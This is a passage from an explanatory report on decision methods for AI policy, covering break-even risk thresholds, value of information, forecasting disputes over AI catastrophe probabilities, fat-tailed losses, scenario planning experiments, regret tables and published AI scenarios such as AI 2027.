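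The break-even shows whether a measure is worth its price, but not how much to spend when the amount can vary. Under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, Gordon and Loeb (2002) found that the best amount to spend on information security is never more than about 37% of the expected loss, because each further reduction in risk costs more than the last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this limit to companies' controls on AI agents. In the release example with a 2% chance of harm, the expected loss is $400 million, so the limit is about $147 million. The limit applies to budgets a company can raise or lower freely, so it does not rule out a $200 million delay that the company must accept in full or not at all.

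### How much to buy

For a range question such as how much computing capacity to order, there is a similar rule. It is known as the newsvendor rule, after a street seller who has to order the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Let $c_s$ be the cost of being one unit short, $c_e$ the cost of having one unit too many, and $F(Q)$ the probability that demand is no higher than $Q$. If the buyer has already ordered $Q$ units, one more avoids a shortage with probability $1 - F(Q)$ and goes to waste with probability $F(Q)$. It is worth ordering as long as

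$$c_s\,(1 - F(Q)) > c_e\,F(Q)$$

The best order $Q^*$ is where the two sides are equal, which gives

$$F(Q^*) = \frac{c_s}{c_s + c_e}$$

If a missing unit costs 3 and an idle one costs 1, the fraction is 0.75, so the company should buy enough to meet demand in three cases out of four. If it thinks any demand between 100 and 200 megawatts is equally likely, it should order 175. Shortages and idle units would then cost 37.5 on average, compared with 50 if it ordered either the middle value of 150 or the full 200.

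The best order size also depends on how uncertain the forecast is. With the same costs and a middle value of 150, a company that expects demand between 140 and 160 should order 155, while one that expects anything from 50 to 250 should order 200. The buyer therefore needs to know the range of likely demand as well as the best guess.

The cost estimates don't have to be exact. If each missing unit costs 2 or 4 instead of 3, the best order in the first example changes from 175 to 167 or 180. The rule assumes a single order and a constant cost for every missing or idle unit. A company that can rent out spare chips has a lower excess cost and should order more. A company that would lose its largest customer at the first shortage needs a different calculation, because the first missing unit costs far more than the rest.

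### What information is worth

In decision analysis, information is valuable only if it could change the choice. For example, the company considering the $200 million delay might think there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model carries a 10% risk of the $20 billion loss, compared with 0.5% otherwise. The overall risk is then 2.4%, slightly above the break-even point, so the company should delay. Delaying leaves it $40 million better off on average than releasing.

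A perfect test would let it delay only if the model was dangerous. That would be worth $800 million in one case out of five, or $160 million on average. The test is therefore worth $160 million minus $40 million, or $120 million. A test that correctly identified both dangerous and safe models nine times out of ten would still be worth about $92 million.

If the delay costs $20 million, the break-even is 0.2% and the company should delay regardless of the test result, so even the perfect test is worth nothing. Spending months refining an estimate may then be good science, but it doesn't help the company decide.

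The same reasoning applies to research on biological risk. Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that after seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. They also said that the likelihood would double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in people's skills. For a government with a break-even probability of 2%, that result would matter if its current estimate was 1.5%, which would rise to 3%, but not if it was 0.3%, which would rise only to 0.6%.

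### Waiting and small trials

Waiting often lets decision-makers learn more before they commit. Courtney and colleagues compare a pilot project to a financial option, because it gives a company the right to expand later without obliging it to. Real options analysis estimates the value of that flexibility.

Suppose a company thinks a new service has a 60% chance of earning $100 million and a 40% chance of losing $120 million. Launching it now would earn $12 million on average. A pilot costs $10 million and will show which outcome to expect. If the company launches only after a successful pilot, it earns an average of $60 million minus the $10 million cost, or $50 million. Running the pilot first is worth $38 million more on average because it lets the company avoid the loss.

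That calculation assumes the opportunity will still be there after the pilot. If a rival might take the whole market during the pilot, the company should still run it if the chance of this is below about 63%. Above that, it should launch immediately. Waiting can also remove options if the company loses its place in the queue for an electricity connection, or if a government puts off training inspectors until it needs them.

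The case for waiting is strongest when a decision is irreversible and good information is on its way. Jones cites Acemoglu and Lensman, who found that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, whereas a company that holds them back can still publish them next year. Delay is less attractive if nobody runs tests in the meantime, since the company would then face the same decision later with the same evidence.

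### Collecting what many people know

Often no single person has all the evidence for an estimate of $p$ or a distribution of demand. In a Delphi exercise, the coordinator summarises the experts' estimates and reasons between rounds without saying who gave them, and stops when the estimates settle. Anonymity prevents a senior person's opinion from dominating. Experts can also add outcomes the coordinator had not considered. The group may still agree on a wrong answer if its members share a bias.

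A prediction market estimates probabilities through prices. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens sells for 30 cents, traders as a group are treating the event as roughly 30% likely. People who know more can profit by correcting the price. But the organiser has to define the outcomes in advance, precisely enough for somebody to settle the contracts. "Will the model cause serious harm?" is too vague. "Will the company report by 30 June that the model helped in an attack costing over $10 million?" is precise enough, although it leaves out every other kind of harm.

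Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy with scores, so forecasters don't need anyone to bet against them. Forecasts about the distant future usually can't be scored until it is too late to be useful, and no one would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction. Reciprocal scoring can get around this delay by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. In some tests, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, it has produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. It depends on people getting closer to the truth when they work harder on a question. Otherwise, they may simply converge on a familiar number.

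### The dispute over AI catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to companies or researchers using such estimates. They first argue that a government's restrictions on freedom are legitimate only if it can justify them to the people affected, especially if the burden falls on a few, such as those who would lose access to open models. They don't think a forecaster's hunch is an adequate justification.

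A probability can be justified by past cases, theory or personal judgement. Car insurers have records of similar drivers, but there are no comparable records for losing control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small ones hit the Earth and know how frequency falls with size, but AI has no such pattern to extrapolate from. Forecasts of AI extinction risk therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

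Track records cannot show which forecasters to believe about rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. Telling them apart with confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. A community of forecasters could therefore exaggerate rare risks indefinitely without anyone detecting it. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect this has happened with AI, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field.

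They also suspect exaggeration because scoring rules reward people who are unsure of a probability for reporting the average of their range, which is often higher than its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. This reason is weaker, because the average is the right number for the break-even calculation. The expected loss is proportional to the probability, so a government that thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% should use about 1%.

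Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that their standard of legitimacy would invalidate much existing law. Governments already regulate pandemic and climate risks that nobody can calculate exactly. Tokson also thinks people can estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities: that someone builds a superintelligent AI, that its goals conflict with people's, and that it then destroys humanity. Each of these events has some precedents. For the last, he suggests the many species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out.

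Breaking the risk into parts can show where people disagree, but it doesn't by itself narrow the range of estimates for the overall risk. If each of the three probabilities could be anything from 10% to 50%, their product could be anything from 0.1% to 12.5%.

Tokson also proposes choosing the policy with the best worst case, a rule called maximin, when a technology poses a "nontrivial risk" of catastrophe. Applying this rule still requires a judgment about probability, because someone has to decide which risks are trivial. Restrictions on AI could also have terrible worst cases, such as a pandemic that a more capable AI would have stopped.

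The break-even calculation can show which policies this dispute affects. Two invented policies illustrate this, using Jones's figures of $10 million per life and $85,000 for American income per person. One is a small programme of research and testing that costs $3 per person and removes 1% of the risk. The other is a slowdown that costs everyone 5% of their income for ten years and halves the risk.

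| Policy | Cost per person | Share of risk removed | Break-even risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | $3 | 1% | 0.003% |
| Slowdown | $42,500 | 50% | 0.85% |

The median superforecaster's 0.38% and the median AI expert's 3% are both more than a hundred times the break-even for research and testing, so their disagreement doesn't matter for that policy. The slowdown's break-even falls between the two medians, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these estimates can't justify it. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* reaches a conclusion that fits these results and that both sides could largely accept. It argues that even a 1% chance of such a technology within a decade deserves a response, and it calls for urgent investigation and precautions without specifying their form.

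Narayanan and Kapoor, however, set a stricter test. They want policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, which could rule out the research programme if it had no other benefits. But to reject the programme on cost, a government would have to believe that the risk was below 0.003% or that the research would achieve almost nothing. If the evidence supports no particular probability, it does not support a very low one either. Aryeh Englander made a similar point in a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, when he asked how they could doubt every forecast and still be confident that restrictions on AI were unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

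That last claim is about $r$, and it matters more than the dispute over $p$. If restrictions increase the risk, $r$ is negative and no probability of catastrophe can justify them. Another reader pointed out that even defining the risk without safety measures is hard, because companies make AI controllable partly to sell it. Forecasters who give a single figure for the risk may be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

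In Jones's model of how much to spend on reducing AI risk, the best amount depends heavily on $r$. In simulations with a risk of between 0% and 2%, it averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in 33% of cases, usually because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. However, these averages are doubtful. At the model's central values, the best amount is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That costs about $134,000 per person at current incomes, while the reduction is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to count the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. Jones's simpler calculation, that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, does not have this problem, but it doesn't estimate how much risk the money would remove.

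Values can matter even more than forecasts. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask what risk of immediate extinction would be acceptable in return for AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year. The answer depends on $\theta$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by half if $\theta$ is 1 and by three quarters if it is 2.

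| $\theta$ | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

These figures use a discount rate of 3% a year. The break-even changes by a factor of about 40,000 between the top and bottom rows, far more than the gap between the forecasts of the median superforecaster and the median AI expert. Both would accept the gamble in the top row and reject it in the bottom row. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5 because most studies of individuals suggest a value above 1, but they warn that people's attitudes to their own consumption may not show what risks humanity should take.

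The point about legitimacy still stands, because a policy can do well in the calculation and yet place most of its burden on people who never agreed to it. A government would have to compensate or persuade them.

### Losses without a stable average

So far, we have treated $L$ as a known amount. But a failure could cause a small loss or an enormous one, so $L$ should be the average loss. If losses are fat-tailed, that average can be impossible to estimate.

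Suppose every serious incident costs at least $1 billion, and the chance that it costs more than $x$ billion is $x^{-a}$. A smaller $a$ means a fatter tail. If $a$ is above 1, the average loss in billions is

$$\frac{a}{a-1}$$

and if $a$ is 1 or less, the average is infinite. The table applies this to a $200 million delay that prevents half the expected loss.

| $a$ | Incidents above $100 billion | Average loss | Break-even probability |
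|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | $2 billion | 20% |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | $3 billion | 13% |
| 1.1 | 0.6% | $11 billion | 3.6% |
| 1.01 | 1% | $101 billion | 0.4% |

Analysts would need records of hundreds of serious incidents to tell the last two rows apart, yet the average loss in one is nine times that in the other. A short record will usually contain no extreme cases, which makes the average look too low. Setting a maximum possible loss makes the average finite, but the answer may then depend heavily on the maximum chosen.

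A similar problem affects very large benefits. In Growiec and Prettner's model, total welfare is finite only if the discount rate is greater than $(1-\theta)$ times the growth rate. With $\theta$ at 0.7 and growth at 30%, the discount rate would have to exceed 9%. At a discount rate of 3%, successful AI has infinite value, so in the model building it is better than not building it unless extinction is certain. At 0.2%, welfare is infinite even without AI, and the model can't rank building AI against not building it.

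A decision-maker can sometimes act without estimating the expected loss, because it is at least as large as any given loss multiplied by the chance of losing that much or more. In the example, the delay pays for itself if releasing now has an expected loss of more than $400 million. A chance of more than one in a thousand of losing at least $400 billion is enough to meet that condition, provided the delay is as effective against the worst harms as against the others. The company then does not need to know how much larger the loss could be, because a larger loss would only strengthen the case for delay.

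It is harder to show that releasing now is the better choice, because the company needs an upper limit on the expected loss, and past incidents cannot provide one if the tail is fat. The company may have to create a limit itself, for instance by giving only a few users access and keeping the ability to shut the model off.

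## When are scenarios the better tool?

A break-even calculation helps only if people can tell whether the probability is above or below the break-even point. A government setting AI policy for the next ten years often can't, and it may not have thought of the right options yet. Scenario planning suits such a decision as long as people understand the causes well enough to work out how each option would turn out in a given future. It takes a lot of senior people's time, so it makes most sense for commitments that last for years or are hard to undo.

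### How planners build scenarios

Most planners use a method called intuitive logics, which Wright and Goodwin (2009) describe in *Enhancing the scenario method*. Suppose a government uses this method to decide when its AI safety rules should start to apply.

The planners first specify the decision and a final year. A question like "Should our rules apply from next year, from 2030, or once tests show a certain ability?" is narrow enough to guide the rest of the work, while "the future of AI" is too broad because almost anything could be relevant to it.

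The planners then list the forces that could affect the result, usually under social, technological, economic, ecological and political headings, and separate what is settled from what is uncertain. Half-built data centres, the date of the next election and the number of inspectors the government can train by next summer are more or less settled, so they are the same in every scenario. The speed of AI progress and companies' willingness to let inspectors test unreleased models are uncertain. The planners draw arrows from causes to effects and group connected forces into clusters.

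Next they rank the clusters by how uncertain they are and how much they would affect the decision, and keep the top two. The election might matter a great deal, but its date isn't uncertain. For each of the two clusters they choose two extreme but plausible outcomes, which combine into four futures:

| | Companies let inspectors test unreleased models | Companies refuse |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves fast | Inspectors find dangers early but struggle to keep up | The government learns of new abilities from the news |
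| AI improves slowly | Inspectors have time to improve their tests | Nobody is sure whether the rules are needed |

The planners turn each cell into a story that runs from today to the final year and explains what causes what. They may also ask what companies, ministries and foreign governments would do to protect their interests in each story. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists the usual standards for a scenario: it should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision and a challenge to what the organisation expects. The four scenarios should also differ in structure, rather than being versions of one story.

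The planners then name early signs of each future. If two companies in a row break a promise to let inspectors test a model, the futures in the right-hand column look more likely. Record spending on chips is a poor indicator because it fits both rapid progress and an investment bubble.

The planners keep the options apart from the stories until the end, then test them against each story. A fixed start in 2030 might do well in the bottom row and badly in the top one. If no option does acceptably in every story, the planners try to design a better one, and this is often the most useful result of the exercise.

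### RAND, Shell and the anecdotes

RAND, the US military and the French government began using scenarios in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell adopted them around 1970. In 1972 Shell's planners wrote a set of scenarios that ranged from oil producers restricting supply to uninterrupted growth. When the oil embargo came in 1973, Shell's managers had already thought through a disruption. Other companies noticed, and by 1981, 38% of the American companies in the *Fortune* 1000 reported using scenarios.

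Shell's success is only anecdotal evidence for scenarios, because nobody knows how the company would have done without them, and companies that wrote scenarios and then did badly have less reason to publicise them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, a scenario about a deregulated, global market persuaded managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail shops. This shows that scenarios can influence decisions, but not that they improve them.

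One field study linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, point out that strong companies may be more likely to plan with scenarios, which could explain the link. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, wrote of the method's "proven advantages", but experiments on it have had mixed results. Several of the six authors had studied scenarios experimentally.

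### Experiments on judgement

*Multiple scenario development* (Schoemaker, 1993) tested whether scenarios make people less overconfident. MBA students forecast quantities they had chosen, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave a range around each forecast. After using scenarios, they widened their ranges. Schoemaker suggested that scenarios counter overconfidence by using another bias. People tend to find a detailed story more believable than they should, so they take seriously outcomes they would otherwise have ruled out. The study had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges simply because they had spent longer on the question.

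An experiment with a control group had a different result. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, had 186 students read zero, one or two scenarios, then forecast figures such as Chicago's murder rate or the world's population over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident than those who read none, even if they had read two that conflicted. These students knew less about the topics they were forecasting than Schoemaker's students did, which may explain part of the difference. If so, scenarios could make officials who are new to AI overconfident but make specialists less confident.

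*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports another problem with showing people several futures. In two experiments, people forecast product demand and the level of a stock index in a best or worst case. Their forecasts were more extreme if they had also seen the opposite case, although what happens in one imagined future has no bearing on what would happen in another. Planners who score an option in a good future and a bad one, side by side, will probably put the scores too far apart.

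Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, had more encouraging results with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, for instance as gains instead of losses. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves.

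Phadnis and colleagues worked with experts who had a real decision to advise on. American transport agencies invited executives, freight companies and planners to one-day workshops on investments such as roads, railways and ports over the next thirty years. The experts judged each investment before seeing any scenario, again after spending the morning on one scenario, and a third time after hearing about all the scenarios.

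Scenarios changed the experts' views without making them more or less confident overall. Experts at a port had changed 69.5% of their 285 judgements by the end of the exercise, but their average confidence barely moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%. Experts at a state transport department changed 55.1% of 343 judgements, and the number they felt highly certain about went from 158 to 157.

The morning's results show the risk of using a single scenario. Of the judgements that changed at the port after one scenario, 47% became more favourable to the investment. The share was 63% for investments that the group had found useful in its scenario and 31% for those it had found wasteful. The researchers assigned people to scenarios at random, so similar experts moved in different directions depending on which scenario they got. Some of this was bound to occur, because the same people's votes determined which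 investments counted as useful. Experts who had been certain at the start changed only 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% overall, so scenarios had the least effect on the people most at risk of overconfidence.

In a study by Phadnis and colleagues, 27 experts at a federal agency workshop chose among four strategies for each of thirteen types of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% of choices to 50% after the experts saw several scenarios, while a more flexible one rose from 12% to 23%. This is the best evidence that scenarios affect the kind of plan people prefer, although the experts could see from the questionnaire which strategies were flexible. The study also had no control group, and its statistical tests treated 351 answers from 27 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The researchers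 didn't test whether the experts' new judgements were better.

Scenarios can also distort probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that experts who worked through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among the more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters. For example, an official might see a 20% chance of new limits on training AI models within five years. If she is then asked separately about limits after an accident, after a treaty and after an election, she may find each story convincing enough to give it 15%. Her total would rise to 45% even though she had learned nothing new.

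### Weaknesses and repairs

Wright and Goodwin give a psychological reason for such results. When people imagine a chain of events, each causing the next, they overestimate how likely the whole chain is. A detailed scenario will almost certainly not happen exactly as written, because every detail would have to come true.

They also think the usual method produces scenarios that are too alike. All four futures come from the two clusters that participants ranked highest, and a different pair could have produced quite different stories. In the government's exercise, the planners dropped the question of whether other countries would adopt similar rules, so none of the four futures shows companies moving abroad. Participants also base their list of forces on what they already believe, regularly emphasising familiar ones such as exchange rates, interest rates and growth. Building a story around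 familiar forces can strengthen the beliefs it was meant to question.

Wright and Goodwin propose four improvements to scenario planning. First, planners should challenge how participants see the problem. Scottish textile companies once regarded one another as their main competitors, so scenarios about Scottish rivals would not have helped them see the real threat from abroad. Second, planners should consider people's motives, since people must pay for prevention now and get no credit for a disaster that didn't happen. Few airlines, for example, would have paid for armoured cockpit doors before September 2001. Third, planners should draw on ideas from crisis management. Fourth, they should compare every option with every scenario in a structured table that shows how flexible the option is, how far it spreads the risk and whether the losses are insurable.

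The table matters because comparing strategies informally can mislead people even when the scenarios are good. Goodwin and Wright (2001), in *Enhancing Strategy Evaluation in Scenario Planning*, warn that informal comparison may lead planners to choose an inferior strategy. In a lively discussion, people tend to favour whichever option suits the most memorable story.

Asking planners for "surprising" outcomes instead of "plausible" ones may help with the lack of variety. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested the stage at which planners choose the extreme outcomes. They asked people for extreme values that were still "probable", still "plausible" or "surprising", for the effects of coronavirus or the British housing market. People gave more extreme values when asked for "surprising" ones, but their "plausible"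 values were no more extreme than their "probable" ones, although the method's supporters say that thinking about plausibility stretches the imagination. The experiment didn't test whether planners make better decisions with the wider extremes.

The people who run a workshop can bias it too. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates first saw real but one-sided accounts of the business environment. These accounts dramatically changed both their view of the future and the scenarios they developed. An AI company's staff would therefore be a poor choice to write the background paper for a government's scenario exercise, unless someone with opposing views wrote another.

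Good scenarios are also of little use if nobody acts on them. Chermack and colleagues describe an exercise at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where planners wrote three scenarios that took account of commercial and foreign spaceflight. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders rejected these scenarios, since many thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and wrote their own based on the centre's past dominance. American astronauts have flown on commercial spacecraft since 2020. The centre did later adopt one idea from the rejected scenarios and formed partnerships with industry. A study of 24 large Australian companies found that most gave few details of how they had built their climate scenarios or used them in decisions, and that many treated the work as a formality. Chermack and colleagues report that the loose rules also let companies choose scenarios that made them look good.

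### Robust decision making

Four scenarios cover only a few possible futures. Robust decision making, a method developed by RAND, covers more by running a computer model of the problem under many combinations of assumptions. Analysts start with an option, find the combinations in which it fails, and look for what those have in common. These shared conditions become the scenarios. The analysts then revise the option and run the model again.

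To illustrate the procedure, suppose a government institute has 40 testers who each work 45 weeks a year, so it can provide 1,800 weeks of testing a year. It does not know how many AI models it will have to test each year, or how many weeks of testing each will take. The table multiplies the two to give the weeks of testing needed each year.

| Models a year | 20 weeks each | 40 weeks | 60 weeks | 80 weeks | 100 weeks |
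|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 300 | 600 | 900 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| 25 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| 30 | 600 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 2,400 | 3,000 |

The institute falls short in five of the 25 cases. All five have at least 20 models that take at least 80 weeks each, and the institute can manage only one case of this kind (20 models at 80 weeks). The scenario that threatens the plan is therefore "many models, each slow to test", since the institute could cope with either problem alone. It could arrange for universities to provide up to 700 extra weeks when needed. That would raise its capacity to 2,500 weeks and leave one case where it falls short, which it might handle by testing only the most capable models.

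Real studies have more inputs and thousands of runs, so analysts use an algorithm to find the description that best fits the failures. Helgeson explains that analysts develop the options and the way they divide up possible futures together, over several rounds. In the toy example, nobody had reason to consider universities until the analysis showed where the institute would fall short.

The analysts chose which cases to include, so five failures out of 25 do not mean a 20% chance of failure. The method also needs a dependable formula. The institute can confidently multiply models by weeks, but nobody has a formula as reliable for job losses.

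### A regret table

Decision-makers can do something similar by hand when there are only a few options and futures. For example, the government deciding when its AI rules should start could consider only the uncertainty about speed. It can impose strict rules now, wait, or build its capacity to evaluate models and bring in strict rules if a stated trigger occurs. Officials might score the results as below, where higher is better.

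Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score available in that future. If $s_{a,j}$ is the score of option $a$ in future $j$, its regret there is

$$R_{a,j} = \max_b s_{b,j} - s_{a,j}$$

| Option | Score if fast | Score if slow | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 9 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Evaluation capacity with a trigger | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
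| Waiting | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose maximum regret is smallest. Here that is evaluation capacity, though it isn't the best option in either future. The government can apply the rule without estimating how likely fast progress is.

In this case probabilities would usually lead to the same choice. If the chance of a fast future is $p$, strict rules have an expected score of $2 + 7p$, waiting has $9 - 9p$, and evaluation capacity has 7 whatever $p$ is. Capacity beats waiting if $p$ is above 2/9, or about 22%, and beats strict rules if $p$ is below 5/7, or about 71%. A minister who puts the chance at 30% and one who puts it at 65% can therefore agree on evaluation capacity, and only someone fairly sure about the speed of progress has a reason to choose differently.

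The two methods can also disagree. Suppose evaluation capacity scored 5 in both futures. Minimax regret would still recommend it, because its maximum regret of 4 would still be the smallest of the three. But waiting would have a higher expected score than evaluation capacity whenever $p$ was below 44%, and strict rules would whenever $p$ was above 43%, so evaluation capacity would not be the best option at any probability. Anyone with even a rough idea of $p$ should then ignore minimax regret.

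Adding an option that minimax regret rejects can also change which of the other options it recommends. Suppose officials add an international pause that scores 15 in a fast future and 0 in a slow one. Its maximum regret is 9, so the rule rejects it. However, it raises the best score in the fast future, which increases the maximum regret of evaluation capacity from 2 to 8. The maximum regret of strict rules stays at 7, so the rule now recommends strict rules. Officials who want a particular answer could get it by adding a suitable option. They should therefore leave out options that the government could never carry out, and check whether removing any other option changes the recommendation.

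All this depends on the scores, and people scoring the options will probably exaggerate the differences between futures, as in the forecasting experiments above. The most doubtful score is the 7 for evaluation capacity in a fast future, because it assumes the trigger works. If ministers ignored the trigger and evaluation capacity scored only 1, its maximum regret would be 8, and strict rules would be the better choice by this test.

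### Plans that adapt

An adaptive plan, such as evaluation capacity with a trigger, includes something to do now, signs to watch, a trigger for each change of course, and a response prepared in advance. It differs from waiting, because a government that waits has no inspectors, no tests and no agreement about what would change its mind.

The trigger has to leave enough time for the response. Suppose officials want strict rules in force before AI systems can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, and need twelve months to bring them in. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold in that time, so the trigger has to be at 20 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it will grow about 3.3 times, and a trigger at 49 hours would be early enough. A government that doesn't know which rate to expect has to set the trigger at 20 hours to be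 safe in both cases. If progress was slow, the rules would then arrive about nine months early. Cutting the response time from twelve months to four would allow a trigger at 80 hours even if progress was fast.

For the same reason, the measurement has to remain reliable up to the trigger. It must also be hard for interested parties to manipulate, since a company might otherwise hold back its best results. Ministers will be tempted to explain the trigger away when it occurs because the downsides of acting are immediate. Parliament can reduce that temptation by passing the stricter rules in advance and writing the trigger into the law.

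Adaptive plans are a poor choice if the harm comes too quickly for any response, or if the early step cannot be undone. If a company could go from a harmless model to a dangerous one within a single training run, a response that takes twelve months to put in place would come too late, wherever officials set the trigger.

### Scenarios about AI

Published AI scenarios range from broad sets of futures to a single detailed story, and they are useful for different purposes.

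The British Government Office for Science first published its five scenarios for AI in 2030 in 2023. In one AI disappoints, in another it disrupts the workforce, and in another highly capable systems behave unpredictably. The scenarios differ in what AI can do, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. A ministry can test a policy against all five scenarios and may find, for example, that its plan for retraining workers depends on companies cooperating. Five scenarios can't cover every combination of these uncertainties, so a policy that does well in all of them could still fail.

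The OECD's AI trajectories to 2030 focus on the speed of progress, ranging from stalling to accelerating. They suit decisions whose timing depends on that speed, such as when to hire inspectors. Because the trajectories are points on a range, a ministry should also consider what happens between them.

Katzke (2024), writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, builds scenarios from parameters, which are features of the world that affect which strategy would work. Anthropic has described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases for how hard it is to make AI safe. The economist Anton Korinek has used three cases for when general AI arrives: about five years, about twenty, and business as usual. Katzke combines the two sets into a grid of nine scenarios.

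A grid of scenarios that varies both how soon general AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe can show effects that planners would miss if they tested a strategy against each separately. A government that knows nothing else might prefer general AI to arrive in twenty years rather than five, because that leaves more time for safety research. But if making AI safe turns out to be easy, it might prefer to have the benefits sooner.

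The trouble is that the number of scenarios grows very quickly. If parameter $i$ has $k_i$ possible values and there are $m$ parameters, the number of combinations is

$$k_1 \times k_2 \times \dots \times k_m$$

A study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield used four parameters with three values each and one with six, giving $3^4 \times 6 = 486$ combinations. An analyst who spent half an hour on each combination would need about six working weeks to assess one strategy. Hua and Belfield instead considered the parameters mostly one at a time, so they missed most interactions between them. Kilian and colleagues used fourteen parameters, which produce 15,116,544 combinations. Assessing them all at one minute each would take almost 29 years without a break.

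Planners can reduce the number of scenarios, but every way of doing so adds assumptions. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts about each parameter and used a computer to group their answers into four clusters. As Convergence Analysis notes, the four resulting scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the experts' forecasts. Clarke and colleagues mapped how 26 parameters affect one another and the risk of catastrophe, so that an analyst can trace a policy's effects. The results could be badly wrong if the links between parameters are wrong, and there are few past cases to check them against.

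Abdelwahed and colleagues used a program, Polyscene, to search for possible futures. They gave it the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and rules about which events could follow which. Six countries make 15 pairs, each of which can be at war or not, so there are $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ possible combinations. Allowing at most five events, the program found eight possible endings, and five of the pairs went to war in at least one of them. Three of those wars had broken out by January 2026, and they were the only ones among these countries. Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three. But the researchers knew about the wars when they published the test, and it is much easier to choose six countries that give this result after the wars have happened. In a similar test on shipping, the program found the blockage of the Suez Canal and the later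 diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. A program like this widens the search for possible futures, but it doesn't identify which ones deserve attention.

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a single detailed story, told month by month, in which AI companies automate their own research and soon have systems far more capable than people. It has two endings, one in which the AI race continues and one in which people slow it down. Because the story gives dates and numbers, people can check it against events, as the AI Futures Project has begun to do. Officials can also use it to rehearse a crisis, asking who would call whom and what powers they would have.

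| Scenario work | Useful for | Weak for |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2030 | Finding policies that depend on one kind of future | Covering combinations of uncertainties |
| OECD, to 2030 | Timing policies to the speed of progress | Questions about control and politics |
| Convergence Analysis | Finding which uncertainties interact and deserve a forecast | Giving officials a manageable set of futures |
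| *AI 2027* | Rehearsing decisions, and checking a causal story against events | Testing whether a policy is robust |

A story's details make it more convincing and less likely at the same time. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$$

A scenario with twenty such steps has about a 1% chance of happening as written. Readers may still think the ending is probable because each step seems reasonable. The low probability of one story doesn't make rapid AI progress unlikely, since many other stories could lead to it, so it is also a mistake to reject *AI 2027* because one of its events didn't happen.

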